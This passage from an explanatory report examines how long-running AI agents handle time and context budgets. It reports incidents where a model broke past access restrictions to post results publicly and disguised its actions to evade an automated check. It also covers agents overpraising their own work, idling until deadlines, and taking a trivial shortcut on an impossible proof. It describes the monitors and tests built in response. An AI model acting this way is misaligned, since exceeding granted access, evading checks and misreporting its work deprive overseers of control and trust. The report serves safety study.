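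Anthropic, which makes the model, also saw it finish early. Its engineers found that summarizing the conversation wasn't enough, because the model continued in the same session and could still hurry. They had the software start a new session with an empty context window and a written handover. This solved the problem but made runs slower and more expensive, and the new session could do good work only if the handover included everything it needed.

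Developers can't rely on the agent to report that it stopped too soon. Anthropic also found that agents tend to confidently praise their own work even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode to illustrate how assumptions built into an agent's software can go out of date as models improve. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a blog post about Anthropic's work, the early finishing was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, so the agent could build an application in one continuous session with automatic summaries. Anthropic had also divided the work into short stretches to help the models cope, and it stopped with Opus 4.6 because they were no longer needed. Developers who keep tasks short for this reason will stop as models improve, especially when customers want longer tasks.

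Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, reports that Cognition now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work overnight. Early stopping still happens, though. Fable 5.1 cut most of the longest AgentTime runs short, perhaps because it considered the tasks done rather than because it thought it was nearing a limit.

### What a model can see of its budget

In current products, almost everything an agent reads or writes counts toward its context window. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, each message and response normally stays in the window in full as the conversation continues. The count also includes the developer's instructions, the descriptions of available tools, the results those tools return and the model's latest thinking. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Fable 5.2, have windows of 1 million tokens. An agent that adds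 2,500 tokens at each step would fill a window of that size after 400 steps.

With every response, Anthropic gives developers a count of the tokens used, and developers can estimate the size of a request before they send it. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic introduced context awareness, which shows the model itself how much room is left in its context window. The software gives the model the size of the window at the start of a conversation, then the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. Developers can add other displays, such as the money spent so far or a rough estimate of how many more tool calls will fit.

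A count of the tokens left in the context window doesn't measure time spent waiting for tools or computing done by other agents. It can also go up when old material is removed from the window. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced context editing, which does this, and a memory tool, which stores information outside the window. With these, an agent can continue long after it would otherwise have run out of room. An agent can use the count to manage its memory, but not to find out when its user wants it to stop.

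According to a public investigation that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite, agents have tried to learn when their runs would end. An agent could use that information to finish its work in time, or to sleep until time is up, as some agents did in AgentTime.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI designed an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it.

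In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on an internal messaging service, but the challenge's instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those. After about an hour, it found a way past the restrictions on its outside access and posted the results, which earlier models had given up trying to do. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it.

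In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the check. It wrote openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was the purpose.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of each run and added a monitor that can pause a run until the user has looked at it. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions because steps that are acceptable individually can together lead to an unacceptable result.

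OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but the replays didn't reproduce the original situations perfectly, and OpenAI was evaluating safeguards it had built itself.

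In both incidents the model was getting around restrictions on access, and neither involved a deadline or a compute budget. The length of the run still mattered, because a cutoff at thirty minutes would have ended the public submission attempt before it succeeded, unless a later run had continued from the first one's notes. As in PropensityBench, a longer run also gives an agent more opportunities.

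Extra time can't be the whole explanation, since earlier models gave up of their own accord. The new model was more persistent, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. The report doesn't separate these causes.

Both incidents are also consistent with a goal that ended with the task, since the public submission and the search for solutions would each have helped the model finish its current job. OpenAI doesn't describe the model gathering resources for a later task or trying to avoid being turned off. In a less serious incident after the new safeguards were in place, a resource the model expected had disappeared, and it explored other machines without a good reason, but it could have been clumsily trying to find the resource.

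*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a run in which a command tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts in a row, with increasingly unusual workarounds. Many agents in the tests with broken search tools also kept trying until an external cutoff stopped them.

The same summary describes a task in which Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. An internal signal that researchers associate with desperation rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped sharply when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. As in PropensityBench, the task was impossible, so a later deadline would not have helped.

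OpenAI has since published a comparison of two models in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI now also monitors Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools. If the company sorted the flags by how long each run had lasted and how much of its budget remained, it could see whether unwanted actions become more common late in a run or close to a limit. It would have to compare similar tasks, because the longest runs often involve the hardest tasks.
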